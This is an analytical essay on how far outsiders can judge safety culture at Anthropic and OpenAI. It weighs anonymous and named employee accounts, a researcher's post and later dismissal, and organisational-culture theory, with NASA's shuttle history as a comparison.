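*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees, has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. The article cites three former employees and two people "familiar with the company" for this claim without naming them.

The claim's main weakness is that it is so general. Almost any company that had grown from seven founders to more than 5,000 people in five years would have a few former employees who thought it had changed for the worse. An outsider would expect to hear this whether or not Anthropic's managers had become less careful, so it should barely change anyone's mind. Five people are also a tiny share of that workforce, but this matters less, because one well-placed person would be enough to establish a particular decision. The article came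 out four days after Axios published its own report on worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

Anthropic's growth is more informative than the complaints about it. Schein expected a strong culture in a group whose founders were alike and whose members had stayed and been through intense experiences together. Anthropic's founders fit this description well. They left OpenAI together, mainly because they distrusted how its leaders handled safety, according to several former employees who spoke to Nolan. Most of their early recruits came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Newer employees now greatly outnumber the founders and early recruits, and many of the newer employees presumably joined for other reasons.

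Schein's theory gives some reason to expect that the original culture has weakened. But a strong culture can be unsafe, because people who agree about the basics may stop questioning them. Former employees have described a possible example at Anthropic, the belief that the company must stay ahead because nobody else can be trusted.

Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Adler said many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Because he is named, readers can judge his experience, but he is reporting the opinions of people in his field about Anthropic's effect on the world, and a company with an open and careful culture could still build something catastrophic.

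Anthropic replied that it wants AI companies to compete on safety and that it remains true to its vision. The quoted reply states a value but does not address whether rapid growth has changed how people work. Daniela Amodei had praised the company's "safety-first" culture in a speech hours before its shares began trading, when she had a strong incentive to present it favourably. Nolan's article would be much stronger evidence if one of the five had described a safety concern that managers ignored in 2026 but would have acted on in 2022.

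### An OpenAI researcher on being allowed to criticise

On 11 September 2026, Tomek Korbak published a post criticising OpenAI and said he was very happy that he was allowed to. His post is better evidence in several ways, because he worked at OpenAI, used his own name, and was exercising the freedom he described. According to The Straits Times, he wrote it while people were speculating about why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were speaking so freely.

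Posts like this are subject to a severe selection effect, though. An employee who felt forbidden to criticise OpenAI would be unlikely to say so on X, so posts about whether staff can speak freely will nearly always be positive. Korbak's post established that he felt free to speak and had not been punished by that date, but not how many of his colleagues felt the same.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak about three weeks later does not prove that his post was naive. He had written about expressing an opinion, while the company's stated objection was about the handling of information. OpenAI may have different rules for the two.

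He may also have misjudged how much criticism managers would accept. A dismissal soon after public criticism is more likely at a company that punishes objection, so it should make an outsider somewhat more suspicious.

### What can an outsider conclude?

An outsider can firmly establish some facts without a theory of a company's culture. These include its formal rules on a given date, the text of its contracts, and events that documents prove or both sides admit. OpenAI's former power to cancel vested equity is an example. An outsider can also be certain that some senior staff hold alarming views and have expressed them while employed, as Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic.

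An outsider can weakly infer how a developer's culture has changed, which is easier to judge than its absolute state, if the evidence is of the same kind at both dates. OpenAI's exit terms have become less threatening since 2024, which makes it somewhat more likely that former employees now speak freely. Inferring more than that would be risky, because the Columbia investigators found that NASA's old habits came back after its reforms. An outsider can also form a tentative view about fear among staff if contracts, named accounts and the treatment of critics all point the same way. The same kinds of evidence allow comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic, but one new document could reverse them.

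An outsider cannot infer what share of a developer's staff are unhappy or afraid, because no public evidence reveals it. Nor can an outsider compare the culture of a company whose employees speak often with that of one whose employees say almost nothing. A record without disasters does not prove that a culture is sound, since NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Outsiders also cannot know how managers would treat a warning that threatened their most valuable model, and the managers may not know until they receive one.
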